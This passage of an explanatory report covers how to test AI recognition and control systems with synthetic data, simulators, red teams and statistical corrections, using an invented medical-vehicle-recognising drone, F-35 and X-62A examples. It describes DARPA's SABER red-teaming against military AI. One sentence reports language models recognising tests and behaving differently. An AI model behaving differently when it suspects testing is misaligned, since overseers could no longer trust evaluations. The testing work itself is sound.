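The second case had the opposite result. Four detectors looked for people and vehicles in 1,610 real images and 446 synthetic ones from a different generator. All four scored higher on the synthetic images, but the top detector was not the same as on the real ones, and three of the six pairs of detectors swapped order. Zhi and colleagues did not calculate the uncertainty in these rankings, so some of the swaps may be due to chance. The synthetic set also showed scenes such as fires, illegal fishing and water rescues, which the real set was not designed to match. The choice of scenes may have contributed to the reversal as much as the generator did.

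Synthetic tests were harder than real ones in the road debris case but easier in the second case, so developers should be wary of simple corrections to synthetic results. The invented drone's simulated miss rate of 0.4%, for example, may not be pessimistic. If past versions of the drone's function ranked in the same order on synthetic and real data, the developer has some reason to use synthetic tests to choose between new versions. That would not justify using the synthetic miss rate in the claim.

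A synthetic dataset can match the summary statistics of the real one and still give different test results. The real road images had an average of 5.49 pieces of debris each and the synthetic ones 5.51, yet every system scored lower on the synthetic set. Averages can also hide how conditions combine. Suppose that 20% of the invented drone's encounters involve muddy emblems and 20% happen at night, in both the real and the synthetic data. In the synthetic data the two conditions are independent, so 4% of encounters have both. In the real war they always occur together, because the muddy vehicles are the ones that travel unpaved roads at night, so 20% of encounters have both. If the function misses 5% of muddy emblems at night and nothing else, its miss rate is 0.2% in the synthetic test and 1% in the war.

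Comparing how the detector itself represents synthetic and real images may be more informative. Liiv and colleagues measured how close the two were in the detector's internal features and found this closeness a useful indicator of performance. They did not formally test the correlation, so the measure can help a developer choose which datasets to examine but can't replace a test on real images.

### Testing whether a synthetic dataset helps training

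Real test cases are also the only reliable way to find out whether synthetic training data has improved a model, and a developer with few of them wants to use as few as possible. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this improvement that limits the risk of a false conclusion.

The developer trains one version of the model on real data and another on the same real data plus the synthetic data. The tester runs both versions on the same new real cases and, for each case, subtracts the second version's error from the first's. A positive difference means that the synthetic data helped. The most direct hypothesis to test is that the average difference is zero or less. Tao and colleagues' method tests a narrower hypothesis, that the differences are symmetric around zero, so a gain of any size is as likely as a loss of the same size.

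If the synthetic data has no effect, reversing the sign of any difference gives an equally likely result. The tester therefore gives each difference a random plus or minus sign, compares the new average with the actual one, and repeats this many times. For example, differences of 4, 3 and −1 total 6, and only two of the eight possible sets of signs give a total at least that high. If the actual average is consistently higher than the random ones, the synthetic data has probably helped.

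The stopping rule works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets in each round that the actual average will be higher. For a permitted false alarm rate α, the tester stops and accepts the synthetic data once the stake reaches 1/α, which is 10 when α is 10%. If the hypothesis is true, the first round is an even bet. At α = 10%, a win multiplies the stake by about 1.93 and a loss by about 0.07, so the stake stays at 1 on average. The payoffs change in later rounds to keep the game fair, and in a fair game the chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10. Nineteen straight wins from the start would be enough to reach it.

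The tester draws the real cases in batches. If the stake falls by half or more within a batch, the tester abandons that batch and draws a larger one. If further wins hardly increase the stake, the tester draws another batch of the same size. The stake carries over to each new batch. The guarantee still holds if the tester looks at the results and decides to continue, which is not true of the fixed tests used for the drone's miss rate. If the real cases run out before the stake reaches the threshold, the test is inconclusive.

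Tao and colleagues tried the method on three tasks and compared it with a sequential test of the average difference. The table gives the share of helpful synthetic datasets that each test detected.

| Task | Tao and colleagues' test | Test of the average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classification | Over 50% after 500 real cases | Needed over 1,000 cases to reach the same share |
| Scheduling packets in a wireless network | 66% after 16 real episodes; 78% after an average of 88 | Almost none after 16; 72% after an average of 144 |
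| Predicting radio signal strength, scored by squared error | 46% after 50 accurate maps; 51% after an average of 227 | 3% after 400 |
| The same task, scored by how well the areas of strong signal overlapped | 93% after an average of 40 accurate maps | 96% after an average of 40 |

False alarms stayed below the permitted 10% throughout. In the radio task, even the accurate "real" maps came from a detailed simulation, so that task tested only the method. The last two rows show that the choice of score can matter more than the choice of test. With the second score, the simpler test did slightly better.

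The method assumes that synthetic data is either helpful or harmless, but it can make a model worse. The tester could also reject symmetry when the average gain is zero if the differences are lopsided in some other way. In the experiments, between 37% and 53% of the synthetic datasets brought no average improvement, and the false alarm rate still held. The test of the average doesn't need the method's assumption, so it is the better choice for a developer who has reason to fear harm.

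A hit-or-miss score would probably be useless for the invented drone. If both versions of the function recognised the vehicle in all 60 real encounters, every difference would be zero and the stake would never grow. The developer could instead score how far away the drone was when it first applied the label "protected", which would differ between versions even without a miss. The encounters would have to be new to both versions, and those from one convoy would not count as independent. Even a clear result would show only that the synthetic images had improved the function, not that they make a fair test of it.

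### A red-team exercise for the invented drone

Researchers have shown many ways to fool recognition software, but DARPA notes that they typically test these attacks with "relatively pristine control" compared with a battlefield. It says the risks to AI systems in military use remain largely unknown. Its SABER programme aims to build a red team that combines physical tricks, attacks on the AI model, hacking and electronic warfare. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for this work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

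DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes plans for one set of exercises on a self-driving ground vehicle and another on a drone. Several features of the plans would also suit the invented drone. Each experiment lasts at least seven days. The red team's access to information about the model varies between trials, from full to almost none, so that the organisers can see how much an attacker's knowledge matters. The red team has no ongoing exchange with the system's operators. The organisers also examine the human supervisor's decisions, which for the invented drone would mean checking the final target list as well as the label.

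An exercise for the invented drone could test an unarmed drone on a test range against three kinds of challenge. Each challenge needs a control, a matching case without the challenge, to show whether the challenge caused any failure.

| Challenge | What the red team changes | Control | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn markings | Mud, fading, netting or damage over the emblem | The same vehicle with a clean emblem, in the same light and at the same distance | "Protected" |
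| Misuse of the emblem | A red cross on an ordinary supply truck | The same truck without the cross, and a genuine ambulance | Agreed before the exercise |
| Jammed sensors | Interference with one sensor, then with several | The same flight without interference | "Protected", with any warning to the operator recorded separately |

Markings can wear without an enemy's involvement. The red team finds the combinations of dirt, angle and light that most harm the system's performance, which an expert's list might leave out.

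Misuse of the emblem is harder to score because a truck with a well-painted cross may look exactly like an ambulance, and no recognition function can distinguish identical images. Testers could count the label "protected" as a false alarm, or accept it and check whether the operator noticed other signs, such as soldiers unloading ammunition. If a developer makes the function less likely to label vehicles with red crosses as protected, it may miss more real ambulances, so testers should repeat all the genuine cases after any such change.

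For every attempt, successful or not, the red team should record the software version, the conditions, the true identity of the vehicle, what the team changed and what it knew about the system. The record should list misses and false alarms separately and keep the raw sensor data so that testers can replay the case through later versions. It should also include how long the attack took to prepare, how often it worked when repeated and which earlier result led to it. Without a note of the earlier result, an analyst might count variations on one attack as separate weaknesses.

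Suppose the team makes 50 attempts on genuine ambulances and causes 20 misses. This 40% success rate is not the drone's miss rate, because the team picked conditions in which it expected the drone to fail and repeated whatever worked. If the same conditions occur in 1 in 500 real encounters, and the drone misses 40% of those, they add 0.8 misses per 1,000 encounters, which is most of what the claim allows. If they occur in 1 in 20, they add 20 misses per 1,000. An enemy who learns of these conditions could make them more common. A team that causes no misses has not shown that the drone is safe either, since the team may have lacked time, skill or access.

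SABER's own measure, as Bastian defines it, rates the red team and not the system:

R = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. Suppose the weights are equal and an attack halves a ground vehicle's average speed, with T and C both at 0.4. R is then about 2.3. If the team learns to produce the same attack in half the time and at half the cost, R rises to 3.3. This 44% improvement exceeds the programme's goal of 40% by the fourth experiment, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before.

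Once the invented drone's developer has trained the function on the red team's cases, the function will probably pass them, so its results on those cases become much weaker evidence about other attacks. The developer should keep the cases to check that old weaknesses do not return, and ask a team that has not seen them to look for new weaknesses.

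## Measuring how far a simulator can be trusted

The hypothetical drone missed 40 of the 10,000 simulated medical vehicles. Anyone using that 0.4% miss rate as evidence about real ambulances first needs to know the size of the simulation-to-reality gap.

The gap can mislead testers in either direction. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of self-driving and driver-assistance systems. It uses "false confidence" for cases where a simulator fails to expose a failure that happens in reality, and "false alarms" for failures that happen only in the simulator. For the invented drone, false confidence could put an ambulance on a target list, while a false alarm would waste engineers' time on a fault the drone doesn't have. Testers can guard against false confidence by setting a stricter pass mark in the simulator,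 but should then expect more false alarms.

### Sensors, physics and the behaviour of others

A simulator has to reproduce what the sensors record, how things move, and how other people and machines behave. It can reproduce one of these well and another badly.

Sensors are the easiest to check. A tester can film a truck on the range, render the same truck from the same position in the same light, and compare the two images. Images from a generative model need the same comparison. But visual similarity is a poor guide to whether the remaining differences matter. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a learned system can respond differently to synthetic and real inputs that look alike, while an improvement in image quality may not change its response at all. For the invented drone, a slightly sharp edge on a red cross might matter even if a badly drawn sky did not. Testers therefore need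 to compare the function's outputs on real and synthetic images, as well as the images themselves.

Few researchers trace a simulator's errors from the sensor data through to the test result. The survey sorted the studies' measurements into four main kinds: what the sensors detect, how the system drives, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as crashes. Only 61 of the 235 studies used at least two kinds, and only three used all four. Even those three may not show that a fault in the simulated images caused a different driving decision, or that the decision changed the test result.

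A simulator's physics covers the motion of the vehicle and everything it touches. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a simulator with a real vehicle performing a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round and drives on forwards. The simulator's peak sideways acceleration was between 3.5 and 11 times the real value, but its peak roll (tilt to one side) was only about a tenth of the real value. An engineer using it to judge the risk of tipping over would have seen far too little tilt. Finding the error required comparing the simulated data with the real data.

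The J-turn study also shows why it is hard to check a simulator on dangerous manoeuvres. A failed J-turn can roll the car over, so the researchers used the simulator to find conditions that looked safe and ran the real trials only there, at about 6 metres per second. This was sensible, but it left the simulator unchecked at the speeds where cars do roll over, which is where its accuracy matters most. Its error could be larger or smaller at those speeds.

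The behaviour of other people and machines is the hardest thing to simulate, because they react to the system. Replaying a recording can't show how they would have responded to a different action, because they do the same thing however the system behaves. Developers of self-driving cars at least have plenty of recordings to use. Of the 195 surveyed studies that included other road users, 89 used a dataset of real recordings as a reference.

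Of the things a simulator must model, testers know least about how people will behave in combat. They can measure in advance how a camera records a muddy emblem and how a truck moves, because these are much the same in peace and war. They can't measure how an ambulance driver will react to a drone that nobody has yet used in a war. Suppose the simulated drivers stay on the road, but in 10% of real encounters the driver hears the drone and pulls in under trees, where the function misses 5% of vehicles. These encounters alone would add 5 misses per 1,000, five times the claimed limit, and none of them would appear in the simulation. An enemy's reactions are even harder to predict, because the enemy will try to do what the developer did not expect.

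Human behaviour is usually the weakest part of disaster simulators, too. Engineers know much more about how water flows than about how many residents will ignore an evacuation order or which roads evacuees will block. The simulated physics can also be less reliable in a record flood, because the river may spread over ground where nobody has measured a flow. For a lander on an unvisited moon, the main unknown is the ground, because nobody else is there.

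Language models can add another difference between tests and real use, because they may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Some models have written during tests that they suspected they were being tested.

### Accrediting a simulator for one purpose

A simulator is software, so it also needs to be verified and validated. Verification would include checking that the simulated sun is at the right height for the date and time. Validation would include checking whether the invented drone's function misses muddy emblems as often in rendered scenes as on the test range. Officials use both results to decide whether to accredit the simulator for one stated purpose.

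The decision to accredit a simulator has to take its purpose into account, because a simulator can be good for one job and useless for another. *SimFoundry* (2026) compared the success rates of several robot control systems in a simulator and in reality. On a task of stacking dishes, one system succeeded in 100% of real attempts but 34% of simulated ones, another in 100% and 64%, and a third in 40% and 0%. The correlation between real and simulated rates was 0.88, on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. An official could reasonably accredit this simulator for picking out the weakest system, but not for estimating how often any of them will succeed.

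A simulator can also overstate performance. *DreamFAR* (2026) describes a learned simulator for robots and compares 32 simulated episodes with 32 real ones for each of six combinations of task and control system. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.71, but the simulator tended to show the robot getting further through its task than it really did. So a developer can't assume that every simulator understates performance, or that a correction for one simulator will work for another.

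Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish four uses of simulated results: finding failures, comparing versions, deciding whether a system passes, and estimating the risk in operation. Each needs different evidence. For the invented drone, an accreditation might read:

> This simulator is acceptable for comparing versions of the recognition function on clean and muddy emblems, in daylight, at distances of 200 to 1,000 metres, but not for estimating how often the function misses medical vehicles.

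Using the simulator later for night flights, or to support the claim of fewer than 1 miss in 1,000, would require a new decision and new evidence. Agreement between two simulators wouldn't be enough, because both may rest on the same wrong assumption.

### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35, an American fighter aircraft, shows how long this process can take. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, the aircraft's test plan required 64 combat trials in a simulator called the Joint Simulation Environment. These trials were to include modern weapons, in realistic numbers, of an adversary with comparable forces. Live trials are a poor substitute because a test range would need many of an enemy's newest air defences. The simulator links cockpits so that pilots of different aircraft can fly in the same simulated battle.

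The F-35 programme office took over the simulator's development from the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, in 2015, and DOT&E then recorded several delays. By 2020, the simulator was more than three years late and the programme hoped to finish it in the second half of 2021. By 2022, the target had moved to the end of August 2023. In its *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* report for that year, DOT&E considered even this date at risk, because the team might find more deficiencies and accreditation might take longer than planned.

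Much of the work involved comparing the simulator with flight-test data, both part by part and as a whole. The modellers can use such data to check whether the simulated F-35 flies and senses like the real one, but not whether a simulated enemy crew reacts as a real one would. They depend on military intelligence for that, so they are least able to check the part of the gap between simulator and reality that is hardest to close.

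The programme certified the simulator as ready in September 2023, on the recommendation of the operational test agencies. DOT&E's 2023 edition notes that the simulator still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements. Certifying it wasn't necessarily a mistake, because accreditation requires only that a simulator's known faults be acceptable for its purpose, and the programme planned to correct these faults before and during the tests of the aircraft's next upgrade. The count alone doesn't show whether the deficiencies were acceptable, since that depends on what they were.

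Pilots finished the 64 trials on 21 September 2023 (Breaking Defense, 2023), and DOT&E published its final report the following February. By then, the manufacturer had produced more than 900 aircraft. The simulator could still help commanders decide how to use the F-35 and engineers decide what to fix, but it came too late to inform the decision to build most of those aircraft. A programme that depends on a simulator for its main evidence should therefore schedule the simulator's accreditation as carefully as the aircraft.

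The number of trials is also limited, because people fly this simulator and it can't run thousands of battles overnight. Even if all 64 trials had succeeded, they would have supported only the claim that the failure rate in simulated battles is at most about 4.6% per trial.

Programmes may be tempted to reuse an expensive simulator. In 2020, DOT&E was concerned when the programme office moved management of the JSE into its training department, because scored tests would still need adequate fidelity. A trainee can learn a lot from a simulated missile that turns slightly too fast, but a tester may reach the wrong conclusion from it. According to the Air Force Test Center's *AFOTEC finalizes JSE accreditation*, the JSE is now expanding to other aircraft. Each aircraft will need its own comparison with flight data.

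### Correcting the simulated rate with matched trials

Accreditation gives a yes or no for one purpose. A developer who wants a number can instead use real trials to correct the simulated rate. In a matched trial, testers stage an encounter on the range, then recreate it in the simulator with the same vehicle, distance, light and version of the software. They score each result as 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The corrected estimate is

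simulated miss rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the matched trials.

The average difference between real and simulated results measures how far the simulator is off, and adding it to the simulator's estimate removes the bias. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the simulator is bad, but a bad simulator leaves it very uncertain.

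Suppose the invented drone's developer recreates all 200 staged encounters in the simulator. The function missed three vehicles on the range, but in the simulator it misses only one, in a different encounter. The range therefore had two more misses in 200 encounters, a difference of 1 percentage point. Adding this to 0.4% gives a corrected miss rate of 1.4%. The table gives its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

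| Evidence | Estimated miss rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 staged encounters alone, with 3 misses | 1.5% | 0.86 points |
| With simulation, where the simulated miss is in a different encounter from the real ones | 1.4% | 1.0 point |
| With simulation, where the simulated miss is in the same encounter as a real one | 1.4% | 0.70 points |

In the second row, the developer is less certain after running 10,000 simulations than before. When misses are rare, the standard error is roughly the square root of a count, divided by the number of trials. Without simulation, the count is the three real misses. Adding simulation changes the count to the number of encounters in which the real and simulated results differ, which is four if the misses all fall in different encounters and two if one of them coincides. Simulation therefore helps only when real and simulated misses occur in the same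 encounters. In the last row, it reduces uncertainty as much as nearly 100 extra staged encounters would.

Running more simulations would hardly change these figures. With 10,000 simulations, chance adds only about 0.06 points of uncertainty to the simulated rate. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 matched trials.

The standard error can also be too small. If the three real misses had matched three simulated ones, every difference would be zero and the formula would give almost no uncertainty. But by the rule of three, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 1.5% after 200 trials without a disagreement. When failures are rare, a method that gives valid limits for small samples is safer than the plain standard error.

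The correction is valid only if the matched encounters are a random sample of the conditions in the large simulation. If testers staged mostly easy encounters, they would correct the simulator only for easy encounters. The developer also should not adjust the simulator until it reproduces the 200 results and then use the same results for the correction, because the differences would shrink without the simulator getting better at predicting new encounters.

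Even a valid correction gives the miss rate on the test range, not in war. The simulator could match the range perfectly and still be wrong about the battlefield, because neither the hired driver on the range nor the simulated one hides under trees. The developer could instead compare the simulator with operational data by recreating the 60 real encounters in it. But at a simulated miss rate of 0.4%, there is a 79% chance that the simulator would also show no misses, and 60 pairs of successes would reveal little about failures.

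### Savings in robotics

Robotics researchers have tried the method on systems they can test many times, which lets them measure what it saves. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them in a target place. They made digital copies of about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit such as 0.5 for picking up an object but failing to place it.

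In their first experiment, the researchers trained the arm to move a tomato and tested it on other objects. With 60 matched evaluations and 700 extra simulations, the average width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching that width without simulation would have taken over 25% more real evaluations. For a second control system, trained on seven objects, the saving in real evaluations was more than 20%. Most of the benefit came from the first 500 simulations.

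The saving vanished when the researchers left out one of the four starting positions. That position was harder than the others both in reality and in the simulator, which had produced much of the correlation. Among the remaining three, the correlation dropped from 0.59 to about −0.05, and the simulator couldn't predict which attempts would go well. The invented drone's developer could be misled in a similar way. If night encounters are harder than day encounters both in reality and in the simulator, the results may correlate well overall even if the simulator can't predict which night encounters end in a miss.

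*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant called control variates. It multiplies the simulated results by a weight before making the correction, and the weight depends on how strongly they correlate with the real results. If there is no correlation, the best weight is zero and the estimate uses only the real trials. For the invented drone, this would avoid the increase from 0.86 to 1.0 point.

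Even with unlimited simulation, the variant still needs a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original number of real trials to reach a given precision, where ρ is the correlation. That fraction is 75% at a correlation of 0.5, about half at 0.7, and about a fifth at 0.9.

Luo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.995 between simulated and real results when they estimated how close a self-driving car comes to other vehicles at intersections. With 138 matched drives and 781 extra simulations, they reached the precision that would have required 807 real drives without simulation. However, the simulator rebuilt each scene from a recording of the real drive, so close agreement was to be expected. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07, and simulation barely improved the precision. A learned function that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the command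 raised the correlation to 0.62. But training it used 50 of the 200 matched trials, and the variance of the final estimate (the square of its standard error) fell by only about 6%.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) tested the correction on two control systems that made a robot arm grasp an E-shaped object. Each estimate combined 20 matched trials with 1,000 simulations. The researchers used three sets of 20 trials for each system and checked the estimates against 300 other real trials. One system succeeded in 65% of those 300 trials. For that system, the three sets of real trials alone gave estimates of 75%, 55% and 75%, and the corrected estimates were 70%, 66% and 71%.

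| Test | Matched trials | Correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections (Luo and colleagues) | 138 | 0.995 | Same precision as 807 real drives |
| Four-legged robot (Luo and colleagues) | 200 | 0.07 | Almost no saving |
| Arm trained on one object (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% of hardware trials saved |
| Arm trained on seven objects (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% saved |
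| The same arm, without the hardest position (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | −0.05 | No saving |
| Arm grasping a letter, first system (*Beyond Binary Success*) | 20 | Not given | Spread of estimates fell from 11.5 to 2.6 points |
| Arm grasping a letter, second system (*Beyond Binary Success*) | 20 | Not given | Spread fell from 5.8 to 2.9 points |

The last two results are encouraging but rough. At a success rate of about 60%, estimates from 20 trials should have a spread of about 11 points by chance alone, so the uncorrected spread of 5.8 points was unusually small. Three sets are too few to measure a spread well. The corrected estimates for the first system were also all above 65%.

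Researchers disagree about which version is safe to use. Badithela and colleagues warn that control variates can give intervals that are too narrow when there are few trials. In a test that used one simulator in place of reality, those intervals contained the true average less often as the researchers added simulations. Their own method gives wider intervals, but it guarantees the stated confidence for any number of trials, which matters more for a safety claim.

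Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) object in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* that none of these corrections makes full use of simulation, because the small number of real trials always limits the gain. They instead use a collection of deliberately varied simulators to predict whether the next real result will be above or below the average so far. They place an imaginary bet on each prediction, larger when the simulators give a clearer signal, and weight each real result by the size of its bet. This can be more accurate than a plain average if the bets reduce the variance by more than the bias they introduce. A simulator can therefore be useful without closely resembling reality, as long as its predictions are informative. But the possible bias makes the method harder to defend to a regulator than a correction that is right on average.

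These methods all estimate averages, and in the robot trials success and failure were both common. The claim about the invented drone concerns a very rare failure, where matched trials help much less. Suppose the developer improves the function until its simulated miss rate is 0.05%. To show that the real rate is below 0.1%, they would have to show that misses that the simulator doesn't reproduce occur in fewer than 0.05% of encounters. By the failure-free formula, that takes about 6,000 matched trials without such a miss, about twice the 2,995 real encounters needed without any simulator. Even with a simulated rate of zero, they would need 2,995 matched trials.

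Matched trials are better suited to more frequent outcomes, such as the average distance at which the function first recognises an ambulance, or its miss rate in a condition where it often fails. They also show which conditions the simulator gets wrong, and so where to run the next real trials. To identify these conditions, testers should report all four counts. In the example with no coinciding misses, these are 3 encounters missed only in reality, 1 missed only in the simulator, none missed in both and 196 missed in neither.

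### The X-62A

Testers can collect real trials much faster if they have a safe way to try new software. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft and to let AI software fly it. A safety pilot on board can disengage the AI, and a safety trip system acts as a runtime monitor.

In August 2020, an AI system defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight, a close-range air battle, in a competition run by DARPA. In December 2022, AI software developed in simulation flew a real aircraft, the X-62A. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flight tests in that campaign, all against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, as saying that the team had no major problems but found, as expected, "some differences compared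 to simulation-based results". The announcement doesn't describe the differences or give their size, so readers can't use it to estimate the gap between simulation and flight for another aircraft.

The programme replaced the simulated parts of the test with real ones in stages. The first flights used a real aircraft in real air against a simulated enemy. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. Testing in stages is useful beyond aviation because, when a problem appears, engineers have a good idea which newly real part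 revealed it.

Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. An official told AFRL that the team could test software, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours. This is an excellent way to find and close gaps between simulator and aircraft, but the flights are weak evidence of reliability because few of them tested the same software. Even 21 safe flights of a single version would only support the claim that the failure rate is no more than about 13% per flight.

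The safety record also reflects the AI and its safeguards working together, in practice dogfights whose rules both sides knew. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials declined to say how often the AI won, citing national security. They also said that an aircraft controlled by machine learning still had no route to flight certification. The flights achieved the programme's stated aim of showing that pilots can test such software safely in the air. It remains unknown how the software would perform against an enemy pilot.

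The developer of the hypothetical drone could use this approach by flying the recognition function on a crewed aircraft or an unarmed drone and recreating each flight in the simulator the same day. Only pairs of real and simulated flights that used the current software version should count towards a correction, because a difference measured on an earlier version may no longer apply.

### Finding simulated failures in recorded data

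Testers sometimes can't stage a failure they found in simulation, or can't afford to stage every one. They may be able to find a real recording of the same situation instead. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to search for one automatically.

The tester describes the failure scenario in Scenic, a programming language for specifying which objects are present and how they may behave. In one of the researchers' examples, a car follows its lane, then changes lane to avoid a stationary car 1 to 15 metres ahead. The search program uses labels for each object's type, position and action (such as "follow lane" or "turn left") at every moment, not the images themselves.

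The program first assigns each object in the scenario to a recorded object of the same type. It then moves through the recording, checking at each step whether the recorded actions are among those the scenario allows. If the assignment fails, it tries another. In a worked example with two recorded cars, the program first assigns the parked car to the role of the car that changes lane, which doesn't fit. It then swaps the two and finds a match over five time steps. The tester then runs the real system on the matching recordings. If the system fails on those too, the simulated failure was probably genuine.

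Kim and colleagues prove that the search finds a match exactly when the labels contain one, so its results are only as good as the labels. Some labels came from an AI model that classified the cars' behaviour and could be wrong. The tester also has to choose how long a match must last, because a very short one may be a coincidence. In the experiments, the researchers searched five 20-second videos from Boston for each of four driving scenarios. Their program was more accurate and far faster than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two older AI models that can answer questions about video. The experiments did not test the next step, which is to check whether failures found in simulation recur on the matching recordings.

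The method suits recognition functions, which can process a recording without changing what happens in it. It is less suitable for software that steers because, as with replay, the recorded events cannot change in response to the steering. Testers should also check that the developer did not train the system on the matching recordings.

For the invented drone, a search of 60 recorded encounters may well find none that match the conditions of a simulated failure. That would mean the record lacks those conditions, and the failure could still be real. The developer could extend the search to an ally's recordings, but would need more than a handful of matches to dismiss a failure. Suppose the function misses 4% of muddy emblems at dusk in the simulator, and the search finds 10 real encounters of that kind, all of which the function gets right. If the real miss rate were also 4%, the function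 would still get all 10 right 66% of the time. The developer would need 74 matching encounters without a miss to conclude with 95% confidence that the real rate is lower than the simulated one.

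## Searching for rare failures and estimating their probability

A good system works properly in most simulator runs, so testers who want to study its failures have to steer the simulation towards them. Testers may want to find any failure, find the failure most likely to happen in use, or estimate the total probability of failure. A method that suits one of these goals may be useless for the others.

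Searching for any failure, known as falsification, helps engineers debug a system but can produce absurd cases. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that an oncoming car can always swerve into a self-driving car's lane at the last moment. A search can therefore nearly always produce a crash. Searching for the most likely failure avoids this problem, but that failure's probability may be a poor guide to the total probability of failure. Suppose the invented drone's most likely way of missing an ambulance has a probability of 1 in a million per encounter, and 5,000 other ways each have a probability of 1 in 5 million. The total is then about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the probability of the most likely failure.

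The hypothetical drone's simulated misses are common enough to count directly. If the developer reduced the simulated miss rate to 1 in 100,000, plain simulation would need about 10 million encounters to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value, and special methods would start to become worth using.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, a method from Lee and colleagues, searches for the most likely failure. A program controls everything random in the simulation, such as the wind or the actions of other pilots, and learns how to make the system fail.

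1. Testers write down how likely each disturbance is in normal use.
2. The program picks a disturbance and the simulator moves forward one step. The program's reward is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances cost it more.
3. If the run ends in a failure, the program gets a bonus. If not, it gets a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failing.
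4. The program repeats this thousands of times. It spends more runs on the openings that have scored best, but still tries neglected ones. At the end it returns the best run.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the highest-scoring run is the most likely failure the program has found. The miss distance matters early on, when no run has failed, because it shows whether the search is getting closer to a failure.

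Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and instructs them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace another system, TCAS. The researchers had only a compiled program and couldn't see its internal state, so their search program chose seeds, the numbers that start a simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so engineers could replay every failure.

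They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulations for each, and found near collisions in 18. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, they found 25. Random simulation with the same computing time as the two-aircraft search found none.

The 18% is the success rate of the search, and ACAS X fails far less often than that. In a separate set of nearly 6 million simulated encounters, a later prototype had about 1.7 near collisions per 10,000, compared with 2.2 for TCAS.

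The individual failures were more useful to the developers than the count. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft instead of away from it. In several three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three got the same instruction. They closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of this problem and was working on it.

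A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and rewards the program when one fails and the other doesn't. Among 2,700 starting positions, it found 10 from which aircraft using ACAS X could have a near collision but aircraft using TCAS could not, and 22 for which the reverse was true. The invented drone's developer could use this variant after retraining to look for ambulances that the old version recognises but the new one misses.

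The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay and the sensors had no noise, so the search could not find failures caused by sensor noise or by a pilot who ignored an instruction. The developers also tested ACAS X in the air. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2025 review, describes two major rounds of scripted flights and a nine-month evaluation in real operations across the United States. Scripted flights have to keep the aircraft safely apart, so they can't reproduce the near collisions that a search finds.

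### Importance sampling

To estimate the total probability of failure, testers can make failures more frequent and then correct for having done so. Let x stand for the random conditions of a run, and f(x) for their probability density in use. Let I(x) be 1 if the system fails under those conditions and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of failure is

p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx.

Testers choose another density, q(x), that produces failures more often. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the value unchanged:

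p = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The probability of failure in use is the average of I(x) f(x)/q(x) over runs x drawn from the test distribution q, where f is the distribution of runs in use and I(x) is 1 if run x fails and 0 otherwise. Testers estimate it by drawing n runs from q, giving each failure the weight f(x)/q(x), adding up the weights and dividing by n. If some conditions are 1,000 times as common in the test as in use, a failure under them counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average, provided that q can produce every failure that could happen in use.

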